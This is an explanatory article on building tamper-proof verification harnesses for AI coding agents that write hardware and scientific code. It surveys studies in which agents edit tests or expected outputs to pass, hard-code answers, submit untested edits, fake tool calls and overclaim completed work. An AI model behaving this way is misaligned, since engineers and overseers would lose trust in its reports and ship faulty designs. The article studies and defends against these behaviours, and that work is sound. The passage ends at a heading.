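# Fixed verification harnesses for AI coding agents that write hardware and scientific code

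## How simulated code is tested, and where a false success can enter

A verification harness is the set of programs and data that engineers use to decide whether a circuit design or scientific program meets its specification. It contains the test inputs, the expected outputs, a script that compares these with the actual outputs, and the tools that run the tests. Language models now write both the designs and the harnesses, working as agents that edit files and run tools in a loop until they decide the task is done. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent that writes the program also writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures and reports that the work is ready. A false success occurs when that report is wrong. A fixed harness, which the agent can run or submit to but cannot change, rules out some of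 the ways this can happen, but not all.

### Circuits written as code

Digital designers describe a circuit as text, in a language such as Verilog, at the register-transfer level (RTL). RTL code lists the circuit's registers, which are small memories that hold a value until the next clock tick, and the logic that computes their next values. A program called a synthesizer later turns the code into a network of gates. Before manufacture, engineers mostly rely on simulation to learn how the circuit behaves. A simulator reads the RTL code and computes how the circuit's signals would change for a given series of inputs. According to the documentation of Icarus Verilog, an open-source simulator, this requires no information about the manufacturing technology, so simulation can begin as soon as there is code.

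The circuit being tested is called the design under test. A second piece of code, the testbench, feeds it inputs (the stimulus) and observes its outputs. Engineers often write the testbench in the same language as the design, but the testbench has no inputs or outputs of its own and never becomes hardware, according to the University of Washington's *Advanced Testing I* (2026).

The simplest testbench only saves the inputs and outputs for a designer to inspect. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia recommend this for early work and a self-checking testbench afterwards, because comparing outputs by hand after every change is tedious and error-prone. Self-checking requires an oracle, meaning a source of expected outputs. The oracle can be a hand-worked table, published test vectors, or a reference model, which is an executable description of what the design should do. Self-checking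 also requires a script that compares observed with expected outputs and decides whether the design passes. The script can be in a different language from the circuit. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) describes a system called AutoBench in which a language model writes the checker in Python, partly because models produce Python more reliably than Verilog.

### Why both fields compare against a reference

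A defect that reaches the factory can force a company to manufacture the chip again, adding cost and delay. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason checking before manufacture matters so much, and describes simulation as the dominant method. Formal methods, which prove properties of a design mathematically, can reach rare cases that simulation misses, but they scale poorly to large designs.

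Even with all this checking, few chips work the first time. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported that their first silicon was a success, down from 14.4% two years earlier. The survey does not establish why. Errors in logic and function are still a major reason chips have to be manufactured again, along with problems in firmware, power, timing and security. Siemens EDA also found that verification takes roughly half of project time, so it is an obvious job to give to an agent.

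Scientific programs are easier to correct after release than hardware, but their errors can be hard to see. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied agents that write finite element code, which divides a structure into many small pieces to compute how it deforms. Such a program can finish and print plausible numbers while solving the wrong problem. Hamdi and colleagues therefore ran each generated program on prescribed inputs and compared its outputs with those of a reference implementation. Such comparisons need a tolerance because rounding and the division into pieces cause small, harmless differences.

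Scientists often have no reference, because the program is meant to compute something nobody knows yet. Software researchers call this the oracle problem. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, lists several substitutes. One is to compare the outputs with those of an earlier version, which reveals new errors but not old ones. Another is to compare them with those of an independently written program, though independent programmers sometimes make the same mistake.

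### A saturating adder

An adder for two 8-bit numbers is about the smallest design in which all of these problems can occur. Eight bits hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the specification has to define what happens when a sum is larger. A wrapping adder drops the carry and continues from 0, so 200 + 100 gives 300 − 256 = 44. A saturating adder gives the maximum, 255. Audio circuits often need saturation because clipping a loud sound at the maximum distorts the signal less than jumping to a low value.

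Suppose the specification asks for a saturating adder and the agent writes this:

```verilog
module adder (input [7:0] a, input [7:0] b, output [7:0] y);
  assign y = a + b;
endmodule
```

The first line declares two 8-bit inputs and an 8-bit output, and the `assign` line connects the output to the sum. The example has no registers. Because `y` is only eight bits wide, the sum's ninth bit is lost and the adder wraps around. The code still compiles without errors or warnings. A correct version would compute the sum in nine bits and output 255 whenever the ninth bit is 1.

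Here is a test of four input pairs, with the outputs that the specification requires and those that the wrapping design produces.

| Pair | a | b | True sum | Expected output | Wrapping design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | match |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | match |
| 3 | 200 | 55 | 255 | 255 | 255 | match |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 255 | 44 | mismatch |

Only pair 4 exposes the fault. A wrapping adder and a saturating adder give the same result for pair 3 because its sum just fits, even though the pair appears to test the limit.

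Of the 65,536 possible input pairs, 32,640 overflow. Four pairs drawn at random would miss the fault about 6% of the time. Hand-picked pairs can easily do worse, since someone who thinks of addition in terms of small sums might write fifty tests without an overflow.

The oracle for this adder could be one line of Python. But Python integers have no upper limit, so `a + b` gives 300, and the writer has to add the cap at 255. More generally, *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) states that a high-level program can serve as a reference model only if details such as bit widths, overflow behaviour and initial state are explicit and consistent with the specification.

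### Where the agent touches the evidence

Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026), in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, built an open-source Verilog agent with a typical loop. It reads the task files, edits the RTL, compiles it with `iverilog`, simulates it with `vvp`, reads the output, revises, and signals completion when it judges the work finished. In their experiments, a benchmark then graded the design. An engineer using such an agent on a new design may have no separate grader, so the only evidence that the design works would be what the agent produced. In the adder example, the agent could affect that evidence at every step.

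1. Writing. If the agent writes the four-pair table as well as the adder, one reading of the specification shapes both.
2. Compiling. A clean compile shows that the code is well formed, which the wrapping adder is. An agent that can edit the build script can also change which files go into the simulation.
3. Simulating. The agent chooses which tests to run, and whether to run any. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in the basic version of the agent, Yubeaton and colleagues recorded a completed loop in 91% of runs and a call to `vvp` in 18%.
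4. Reading the log. The log shows 44 where the table has 255. The agent decides whether the adder or the table is at fault.
5. Revising. It can then repair the adder or edit the table.
6. Declaring the work done. The final message is text that the model composes, and it need not match the log.

Prompts and simple gates tighten the last step only a little. Yubeaton and colleagues wrote a stricter prompt that told the agent to signal completion only after all applicable checks had passed, but the model could ignore it. Hamdi and colleagues set up the software around one of their agents so that the agent could submit only if it had run some code and the latest run had ended without an error. The gate did not compare the submitted program with the one that had run, so the agent could test one version and submit another.

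### Three kinds of false success

A fabricated pass is a report of success that no passing test run supports. For example, the agent reports that all four pairs match when it never started the simulator, or when pair 4 failed in the only run. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so it also covers code that was edited after its last passing run and not retested. Hamdi and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.6 Luna had passed its own tests on a program that models the permanent deformation of metal. It then changed the formula for plastic strain (the permanent part of the stretching) and submitted without testing again, so the passing run applied only to the earlier version. The new version produced a negative accumulated strain, which is impossible because accumulated strain is a running total that can only grow.

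An altered-check pass comes from changing the test, the expected outputs or the verdict to fit the design. For example, the agent sees pair 4 fail, changes the expected value from 255 to 44, and runs the test again. Deleting the row would also produce a pass, as would a checking script that always prints "pass". Kimi K3, given the same metal-deformation task as GPT-5.6 Luna, replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. The revised tests passed, but the unchanged program failed three of the five benchmark checks. Editing a test is sometimes right, because expected values can be wrong, but a passing log looks the same whether or not the edit was justified.

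A weak-test pass is a real pass on an unaltered test that fails to catch the fault. For example, the wrapping adder passes if the table stops at pair 3. A tolerance that is too loose can have the same effect. On a problem about vibrating structures, GPT-5.6 Luna set an error tolerance larger than the expected movement, so a program that returned zero everywhere would have passed.

A test is also weak when it repeats the design's mistake. Suppose the agent overlooks the word "saturating", writes the wrapping adder, and computes its expected outputs by wrapping too. The table now lists 44 for pair 4, and the design outputs 44. These files are the same as those left by an altered-check pass, and only their history differs. Sion and April stress that this failure needs no pressure to cheat, since code and tests based on the same misreading will agree and both be wrong. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark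 for agents that write hardware tests, raises the same concern about an agent that develops its stimulus and its reference model together. In the finite element study, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in its program and in its expected results. MSOE's *Testbench Basics* (2023) gives students a similar warning about expected outputs: "Be careful not to use the same code".

### What fixing the harness changes

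Even if an engineer writes the four-pair table and the checking script and puts them where the agent cannot edit them, the agent can still report a pass that never occurred. To rule that out, someone other than the agent, or a program outside its control, has to run the harness on the submitted files and read the verdict. The agent's own report is then not used as evidence, and changes to its private copy of the table do not affect the copy used for the verdict. This deals with fabricated and altered-check passes, provided the agent is kept from tampering with the harness, which takes some engineering. In the system built by Wu and colleagues, the agent develops and can freely revise its own design, reference model and testbench, but after submission a separate evaluator tests the design against a reference model that the agent has never seen.

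A false success can also enter when a program interprets the test output. *iCoder-27B* (2026), an account of training a model to write industrial code, describes testbenches that stopped before completing their checks. Because they printed no failure message, the training system counted these runs as successes. The fix was to accept only an explicit pass and to record a missing verdict separately.

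A fixed harness does not prevent weak-test passes, because it catches only the faults its tests can detect. If the engineer lets the agent write the table and then locks it, any misreading the table shares with the agent's code stays in it. A table from an independent author avoids the agent's misreadings but may contain others, and it still covers only a sample of the possible inputs. *ChipArc* (2026), a study of agents that generate and repair RTL, notes that testbenches have this same limit, so a design that passes can still be wrong.

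Sion and April point out that the set of programs that pass the visible tests is far larger than the set that satisfy the specification. A candidate adder without memory assigns one of 256 outputs to each of 65,536 input pairs. The table fixes four of those outputs and leaves 65,532 free, so 256<sup>65,532</sup> different behaviours pass, and exactly one is correct. Nearly all of the others are absurd, but an agent might really produce a few of them. One design stores the table's four answers and outputs 0 for everything else. Another mistakenly saturates when the sum exceeds 256 instead of 255. That adder outputs 0 for the 255 input pairs that sum to exactly 256, such as 200 and 56, and is right everywhere else. It passes all four rows on an unaltered harness, including the row that caught the wrapping design.

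## How often agents report success that the evidence does not support

In the finite element study of November 2026, agents tested their code before submitting it, but more than a quarter of the submissions were still wrong. Hamdi and colleagues used 17 tasks, ranging from updating the stress in a bar that deforms permanently to simulating the vibration of a three-dimensional body. For each task, the agent had to write one Python function from a detailed description of the physics, inputs and outputs. Six models attempted every task five times in each of two agent programs. SimpleAgent could only run Python code and submit, while OpenHands also had a terminal, a file editor and web access.

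There were 1,020 runs in total. In 94 of them the agent submitted nothing, nearly always because it had used up its budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Of the 926 submitted programs, 677 matched the reference outputs and 249 (27%) did not. The agent had run some check of its own in all 249 cases.

### Six ways the agents' own checks failed

Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in these checks into six categories. The percentages are shares of the 249 wrong submissions and total more than 100% because one run can fall into several categories. The last column adds the kind of false success each weakness leads to.

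| Category | What went wrong | Cases | Share of 249 | Kind of false success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate test configuration and coverage | The tests omit relevant shapes, loads, outputs or internal state | 182 | 73.1% | Weak-test pass |
| Generic consistency checks | The agent takes general properties, such as symmetry, as proof that the numbers are right | 175 | 70.3% | Weak-test pass |
| Non-independent verification | The program and the expected results share an error or an unchecked assumption | 71 | 28.5% | Weak-test pass |
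| Test accommodation | The agent changes the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 30 | 12.0% | Altered-check pass |
| Unverified post-test modification | The agent edits the program after its last test and submits it | 15 | 6.0% | Fabricated pass |
| Ineffective test assertions | The test accepts errors that matter | 11 | 4.4% | Weak-test pass |

Weak tests are the most common problem, and the two largest categories occurred together in 137 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program then failed on a distorted shape. On the same task, GLM-5.2 checked that a matrix was symmetric and that the body responded properly to rigid movement. Many wrong programs would pass those checks, and GLM-5.2's program also failed on the distorted shape.

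Three language models labeled each run independently, and a fourth decided the 145 cases in which they disagreed about any label. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the three models' agreement was 0.88 on untested edits, 0.73 on shared errors, 0.72 on accommodated tests and 0.61 on inadequate coverage, the largest category. The counts for the first three categories are therefore probably more reliable than the count for inadequate coverage.

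Of all 926 submissions, about 8% had shared errors, 3% had accommodated tests and under 2% had untested edits. These figures are minimums because the judges read only the runs that ended in a wrong program, so they exclude accommodated tests in runs that ended in a correct one.

The mix of accommodated tests and shared errors also differed between models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash account for 19 of the 30 accommodated tests. Claude Opus 5, the most successful of the six models, accounts for only one, but seven of its 19 wrong submissions involved a shared error. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model that rarely produces accommodated tests can still submit wrong work because of its own misreadings.

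### Why a misreading can pass every test

An agent's own tests are still worth running. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 33% of the finite element programs right in a single attempt, and 66% when it could run and revise its code in SimpleAgent. These tests are good at catching slips. If the agent types a minus sign instead of a plus in the program, it is unlikely to make the same mistake in the test, so the test fails and the agent finds the error.

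If an agent misreads the specification, correctly implements that misreading, and also derives the expected test outputs from it, the design and the expected outputs will agree for every input. Adding more tests does not help. For example, suppose an agent wrongly assumes that an adder should wrap on overflow and computes the expected outputs the same way. It could test every possible input pair and see no mismatch, whereas an oracle based on the required behaviour would reject the design on every pair that overflows.

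A second author helps because both authors, whether people or models, must make the same mistake for it to go unnoticed. Suppose any author misreads "saturating" as "wrapping" 10% of the time. If one author writes both the design and the expected outputs from a single reading, the error goes undetected in 10% of designs. If two authors divide that work and their mistakes are unrelated, it goes undetected in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of designs. Real authors' mistakes are seldom unrelated, because an unclear sentence tends to mislead everyone who reads it, so the true figure lies between 1% and 10%.

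Hamdi and colleagues used two agents, a coder and a tester. The tester worked from the specification and could run the coder's compiled program but not read its source. In one run, the coder's first program for a rubber-like material agreed with a known exact solution to about 11 decimal places. The tester then found failures under other loads. It also shifted the whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved every interior point equally but did not. The coder traced this to a wrong derivative and fixed it.

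Across 170 runs with two agents, 16 submissions (9%) were wrong. The pairs used two stronger models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which may explain part of the drop from 27%. With Astra as coder, success rose from 82% in a single answer to 93% with Fable as tester. With the roles reversed, Fable's success rose only from 87% to 88%. The study did not test either model alone with code execution, so its results can't separate the benefit of a second agent from the benefit of running the program.

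### Testbenches that accept a correct design

*DVBench* looks at the same problem in hardware, but the agent writes the test instead of the design. Given a specification and a list of the design's inputs and outputs, the agent writes a testbench, which includes the stimulus, the checker and the reference model. It can run the testbench against a correct design through a service that hides that design's code.

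The evaluators then check five things. The testbench must compile, and it must accept the correct design in three runs with different random inputs. It must reject ten mutants, which are copies of the correct design, each with one fault inserted. It must reach at least 90% on each of four measures of how much of the design it exercises. Finally, the evaluators feed the reference model input sequences that the agent did not choose, and its predictions must match the correct design exactly.

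The best of 13 combinations of agent program and model was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra. Its testbenches compiled on all 95 tasks and accepted the correct design on 90, but only 20 met every requirement. Part of that drop comes from the coverage rule, which only 35 testbenches satisfied, so the other 75 were not necessarily useless. Fault detection is more informative. Of the 95 testbenches, 53 caught all ten faults and 42 missed at least one. An engineer who saw only a clean compile and a pass on the correct design could not have told which testbenches missed faults.

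Of the 90 testbenches that accepted the correct design, 26 had a reference model that made at least one wrong prediction on the evaluators' inputs. The same agent had also produced the stimulus, which did not expose these errors. Requiring every prediction to be correct is a strict standard, though. In one task the reference model had the wrong default setting for an idle memory, yet the testbench caught all ten faults.

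Unlike an agent working on a new design, these agents could also run against a design known to be correct, so a misreading would show up as a mismatch whenever the stimulus reached it. If the agent also writes the design, it can repeat the misreading there, and no mismatch may appear. Shared mistakes should therefore be more common in that setting than the 26 in 90 suggests, although *DVBench* does not measure this.

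### Reports that do not match the record

Researchers look for success reports that lack even a pass on a weak test by comparing an agent's final report with the record of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. They gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's reading limit. The prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review.

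The measure was lenient, counting a file as covered if one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those 774 runs (52.8%), the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 213 (27.5%) it did not mention the gap. The agent disclosed the gap in only 152 runs. False claims and omissions together accounted for 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim but often did not mention the gap.

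Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but readers of their reports had a reason to look again.

These rates shouldn't be taken as typical. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. OverclaimBench measures claims about reading files, so it is only indirect evidence about claims to have run a simulation.

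*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares each builder's final report with the record of its work. Nine reports contradicted the record, and in all nine the builder claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which the builder admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. Six of the nine came from tasks that required building an agent from scratch. In four of those six, the builder said that code worked or had passed a check when the final version of that code had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that a program worked on two test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

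The best figures for everyday use come from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). In a random sample of real sessions between developers and agents, 162 of 435 work reports (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels.

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. Only 21 (6%) misreported the result of a check. In one, the agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files examined, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Far more often, the agent had done real work but overstated what it had achieved. In 56 cases (17%), it treated an edit or a limited test as proof that something worked. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in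 for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but the plugin hung immediately. The sample includes only claims that users noticed, so it probably leaves out subtler ones.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a much lower figure, with severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim in a report, including a wrong count of files, whereas Transluce counted only severe cases. The higher figure is more relevant to an engineer deciding whether a report can replace a test run, since a small overstatement about what a test covered can let a faulty design through.

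Checking reports against records can be partly automated. A detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%.

### Hard-coded answers and edited tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured what agents do when they have access to the tests. The benchmark, first released in November 2025, contains 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agent works in a folder that holds the problem, most of the tests and the script that runs them, and it can edit all of these. The researchers looked for answers copied from the tests into the program, changes to the test files, and shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem.

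Nine of the problems were ambiguous, in that the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table keeps these apart.

| Behaviour | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed test files, 145 clear problems | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut solutions, 145 clear problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
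| Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Agents rarely gamed the tests outright when an honest solution could pass, but they often did when the tests were faulty. Although nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, a wrong expected output in a harness may encourage the gaming that the harness is meant to prevent.

Hidden tests caught most shortcuts. Gabor and colleagues hid up to ten tests per problem, and on the clear problems no program with hard-coded answers passed them. In three cases, however, the tests happened to cover too few kinds of input, so a shortcut by Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests without being a general solution.

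The May 2026 version adds newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, all run in the same agent program. Gabor and colleagues saw no clear trend over time across all models, but Anthropic's reasoning models gamed the tests less as they became more capable. The researchers caution that a fixed set of problems gets easier as models improve, so these models may still game tests on harder tasks.

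Higher rates come from training runs, where passing the tests earns a reward. In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), an automated reviewer examined runs in which a Qwen model repaired real software. It flagged tampering with expected results in 3.7% of runs, tampering with the evaluation scripts in 8.3%, and solutions fitted too closely to the visible tests in 30%. The reviewer did not confirm that each case was an exploit, and a model in training may act differently from a released one.

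The model passed the tests in 60% of all runs, but in only 47% of those where it had tampered with expected results and 41% of those where it had tampered with the scripts. This may be because the team had already fixed several known weaknesses, or because the model resorted to tampering when it was stuck. Looking up an existing solution was rarer, at 4.3% of runs, and the model passed the tests in 72% of those.

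The Qwen Team then penalised such shortcuts during training. On three software benchmarks, the share of runs that both passed and triggered the team's monitor averaged 28.6% without the penalty and 0.6% with it. The same monitor was used for both the penalty and the score, so some of the fall could come from shortcuts it did not recognise. But the share of runs that passed without triggering it rose from 40% to 61%.

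### Mistake, overstatement and deliberate gaming

An agent can wrongly report success because it made a mistake, such as misreading the specification. It can also overstate its results, claiming more than its record supports, or game the check, aiming for a pass without doing the work that a pass is supposed to show. Some of these are much easier to tell apart in the data than others.

Overstatement is the easiest to identify because the transcript shows whether the test was run. But comparing the agent's claim with the transcript does not explain why they differ. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent, so the term covers both a model that lost track of which files it had opened and one that had learned to sound finished. They suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, or may never have included cases where a model claimed to have finished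 but had not. They tested neither explanation.

It is likewise easy to detect that an agent changed a test file but hard to establish why. Gabor and colleagues recorded one such case, in which Gemini edited the test script, apparently because it was having trouble with input and output. The submitted program was correct even under the original script, but they still counted the run as gaming because the edit had removed a time limit. Purpose is also hard to establish for cases in the finite element study's category of test accommodation.

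Hard-coded answers are better evidence of gaming, because an agent does not write a list of test answers into a program by accident. But on some of the ambiguous problems, hard-coding was practically the only way to pass.

The clearest cases are those in which the agent's reasoning was preserved. Transluce describes agents that reasoned that they should not disable tests, then disabled them without disclosing it. Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of an incident in which agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Such fakery is a problem for the other studies too, since most of them treat the transcript as a reliable record to compare with the agent's report.

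A reviewer can accept or reject a design without knowing the agent's intent, because a faulty adder is faulty whatever the agent intended. Intent does affect how much protection the harness needs. A read-only test file stops an agent that would edit a test because it thinks the test is wrong, but an agent determined to get a pass may look for another way to get it.

### How far the software results apply to hardware

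*DVBench* is the only one of these studies that covers hardware, and it measures weak tests, not false reports or edited files. The closest hardware evidence on fabricated passes comes from Yubeaton and colleagues, who found that one Verilog agent usually finished without calling the simulator. Its reports could therefore easily have had no test run behind them, but the finding does not measure how often the agent claimed to have run one.

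The software percentages should therefore not be used as estimates for circuit design, but their causes probably carry over, since an agent can misreport a simulation or edit a Verilog test as easily as it can do the same in Python.

Loose tolerances should be less of a problem in hardware, because digital outputs can usually be compared bit for bit. Other weaknesses in testing are likely to matter more, because a circuit's behaviour depends on timing and on what happened in earlier clock cycles. *DVBench* includes a diagnosis of 50 failed runs by Codex with GPT-6 Astra, selected from an earlier round of evaluation. Insufficient testing was the main cause of 35 of these failures. In 11 of those 35, the tests missed a fault in timing or reset, and in another 11 they missed an interaction between successive operations.

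In one of the timing cases, the agent was testing a UART, a circuit that receives data one bit at a time. The agent's testbench held each input steady for 64 clock cycles, so a faulty design that read the input one cycle late still read the same value as a correct one. More tests with the same timing would not have exposed the fault. In another run, the testbench included a phase of more than 94 million clock cycles and ran out of simulation time before producing a result.

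## Keeping the harness and the verdict out of the agent's reach

The verdict on an agent's work should come from tests run after the agent has stopped, on a harness it could not have changed. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a referee for coding agents that follows this rule. The agent works in a container, an isolated software environment. Once the container stops, the host machine takes a snapshot of the files and tests the snapshot. The host also keeps a signed log of every tool call, so an engineer can check the agent's claims about running tests against a record the agent did not write.

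The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for such a run. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 long programming tasks divided into 574 steps, and graded each step separately. A language model then classified a sample of 2,157 closing messages. The graders failed 65% of all steps, and 57% of those that the agent had reported as complete without naming any shortcoming. The messages were more informative for some models than for others. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of all steps and 26% of those it reported as complete, while Grok 4.7 failed 86% and 82%.

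### The procedure in order

For the saturating adder, the agent needs to deliver one file, `adder.v`. The engineer then proceeds as follows.

1. List the files the agent may edit. Here that is `adder.v` and nothing else. A list of permitted files is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it also excludes the files nobody thought of.
2. Lock everything else by hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it. The list of hashes, called a manifest, should cover the testbench, the expected outputs, the checking script and the build script. It should also fix the simulator's version and settings.
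3. Stop the agent and copy only the permitted files into a clean environment. Compiled programs, logs and settings from the agent's workspace stay behind.
4. Rebuild the design from source with the untouched scripts. The program under test is then certain to match the submitted code, so an agent can no longer test one version and submit another.
5. Run the tests under another account. The account that runs the submitted design should have no right to read the expected outputs, change the checking script or write the verdict.
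6. Take the verdict from that run, and store it with the submitted source and the manifest so that someone else can repeat it.

The simulator's settings belong in the manifest because they can change the result. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) audited the testbenches of a public RTL benchmark and at first excluded two valid designs because Icarus Verilog, set to an older version of the language, rejected them.

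A hash also protects nothing unless a program recomputes it from the files. GateTruth's harness stores its container's hash as a fixed string. An automatic check confirms that the same string appears in three places but does not compare it with the container's contents.

For the adder, the whole procedure fits in a short script:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
# Starts as root in a fresh container, after the agent has stopped.
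set -eu
cd /judge                                    # only root can open this folder
sha256sum --check --strict manifest.sha256   # stop if a harness file differs
[ ! -L /submission/adder.v ]                 # refuse a link to another file
install -d -o runner /work
install -m 444 /submission/adder.v tb.v /work/
runuser -u runner -- timeout 60 iverilog -g2012 -o /work/sim /work/tb.v /work/adder.v
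runuser -u runner -- timeout 60 vvp -n /work/sim > outputs.txt
python3 check.py expected.txt outputs.txt > verdict.txt
```

The `set -eu` line makes the script stop at the first error. Root, the administrator account, owns the harness in `/judge`. An unprivileged account called `runner` compiles and simulates the design, with a 60-second limit for each step. The testbench `tb.v` prints the adder's outputs, and `check.py` compares them with the expected values after the simulation ends. If the design doesn't compile or the simulation hangs, the script stops before running `check.py` and produces no verdict.

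In Verilog, the design and the testbench compile into a single simulation, so text printed by either ends up in the same log. The checking script should therefore compare output values and never search the log for the word "pass". The harness can also reject a submitted design that contains commands for printing or opening files, since they serve no purpose in a circuit. The agent can still use them while debugging and remove them before it submits.

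### Counting a missing verdict as a failure

A script that counts only mismatches will report none if no test ran. To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues give a step a score of zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, or if grading exceeds its time limit. For the adder, `check.py` should expect exactly four outputs. If three lines match and the fourth is missing, the check should fail, because the missing line could be for the only pair that overflows.

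Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CLOSER-Bench*, write the same principle as a product. Their benchmark takes hardware agents from a specification to a chip layout, and each required check contributes a factor of 1 if the design passes and 0 if it fails:

G = G<sub>1</sub> × G<sub>2</sub> × … × G<sub>n</sub>

The benchmark multiplies the score for area, speed and power by G, which is zero if any of its components is zero. A small, fast circuit that computes the wrong answer therefore scores zero.

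A harness can hide a failure by recording it as a skipped test, as happened in a project on radio chips. Mittag, Brechtel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic AI for the 6G Physical Layer*, had an agent write twelve signal-processing routines and tested each on ten sets of random inputs. The program that generates the inputs rejects some sets on purpose, and the test script recorded these as skipped. When a missing Python library stopped the generator from running at all, the script recorded that as a skip too and returned success, so a table of skipped tests looked the same as a clean pass. The team changed the script to tell a failed generator from a deliberate rejection. Of the 120 reported runs, 113 passed, six were deliberate rejections and one failed.

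Sometimes a run fails because of the harness, for example when the network fails or a disk fills up. Zhou and colleagues therefore record agent, verifier and infrastructure failures separately. If an agent runs out of time but leaves a usable design, they still grade it. A verifier failure is not evidence for or against the design, so the engineer should repair the verifier and run it again, and until then the design has not passed.

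Repeat runs need their own rule, because an engineer who reruns every disappointing result will eventually see some runs pass by luck. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) log and replace a run if an infrastructure fault spoils it, but never repeat one that has produced a score.

### Four strengths of protection

The full procedure takes some work to set up, and many projects use weaker protections. The table ranks four common ones from weakest to strongest.

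| Protection | Fabricated pass | Altered-check pass | Weak-test pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to edit the harness | Not stopped | Discouraged | Not stopped |
| Difference check after the agent finishes | Not stopped | Detected if the change is still there | Not stopped |
| Read-only harness files | Not stopped | Stopped for the original files, but the agent can edit and run a copy | Not stopped |
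| Separate machine that rebuilds, runs and reports | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |

An instruction not to edit the harness is easy to add and may prevent well-meant edits, such as an agent correcting a test it believes is wrong. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a one-page rules file on four coding agents and concluded that it acted as advice, while a filter outside the agents blocked every forbidden request.

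A difference check compares the files before and after the agent's work. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) describes a study in which each agent received a fresh copy of a code repository. When the agent had finished, a script listed every change outside the task's permitted files, and for most tasks it copied in acceptance tests that the agent had never seen. The new tests matter because a comparison of files can't detect an agent that edits a test, runs it and then restores the original, even though the agent's log comes from the edited test.

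Making files read-only prevents an agent from editing them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) tested this with software tasks whose tests no correct solution can pass, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Read-only tests blocked Claude Opus 4.1's main strategy, which was to change the tests, and did less harm to honest work than hiding the tests did. But agents could still hard-code answers to the test inputs.

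The harness and the verdict need protection from outside the agent's account, because an account that owns a file can usually make it writable again. In Davidovich and colleagues' setup, the operating system makes most folders read-only, and the agent runs as an ordinary user who cannot regain administrator rights. Every program the agent starts inherits the same limits. The agent can still read the protected files, so expected outputs it should not see have to be kept elsewhere.

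Restricting the agent's workspace can also make the agent less effective. When Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and agent program on 89 tasks, their strictest policy lowered every combination's success rate, by 7 to 18 percentage points, and raised its cost. The policy also limited network access and administrator rights, so read-only files account for only part of these effects. With a separate grading machine, an engineer can leave the agent's workspace fairly open, because nothing the agent changes there affects the verdict.

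A container is often separate enough, but containers on the same computer share an operating system kernel. A second physical machine avoids this.

### From a written rule to a separate verifier

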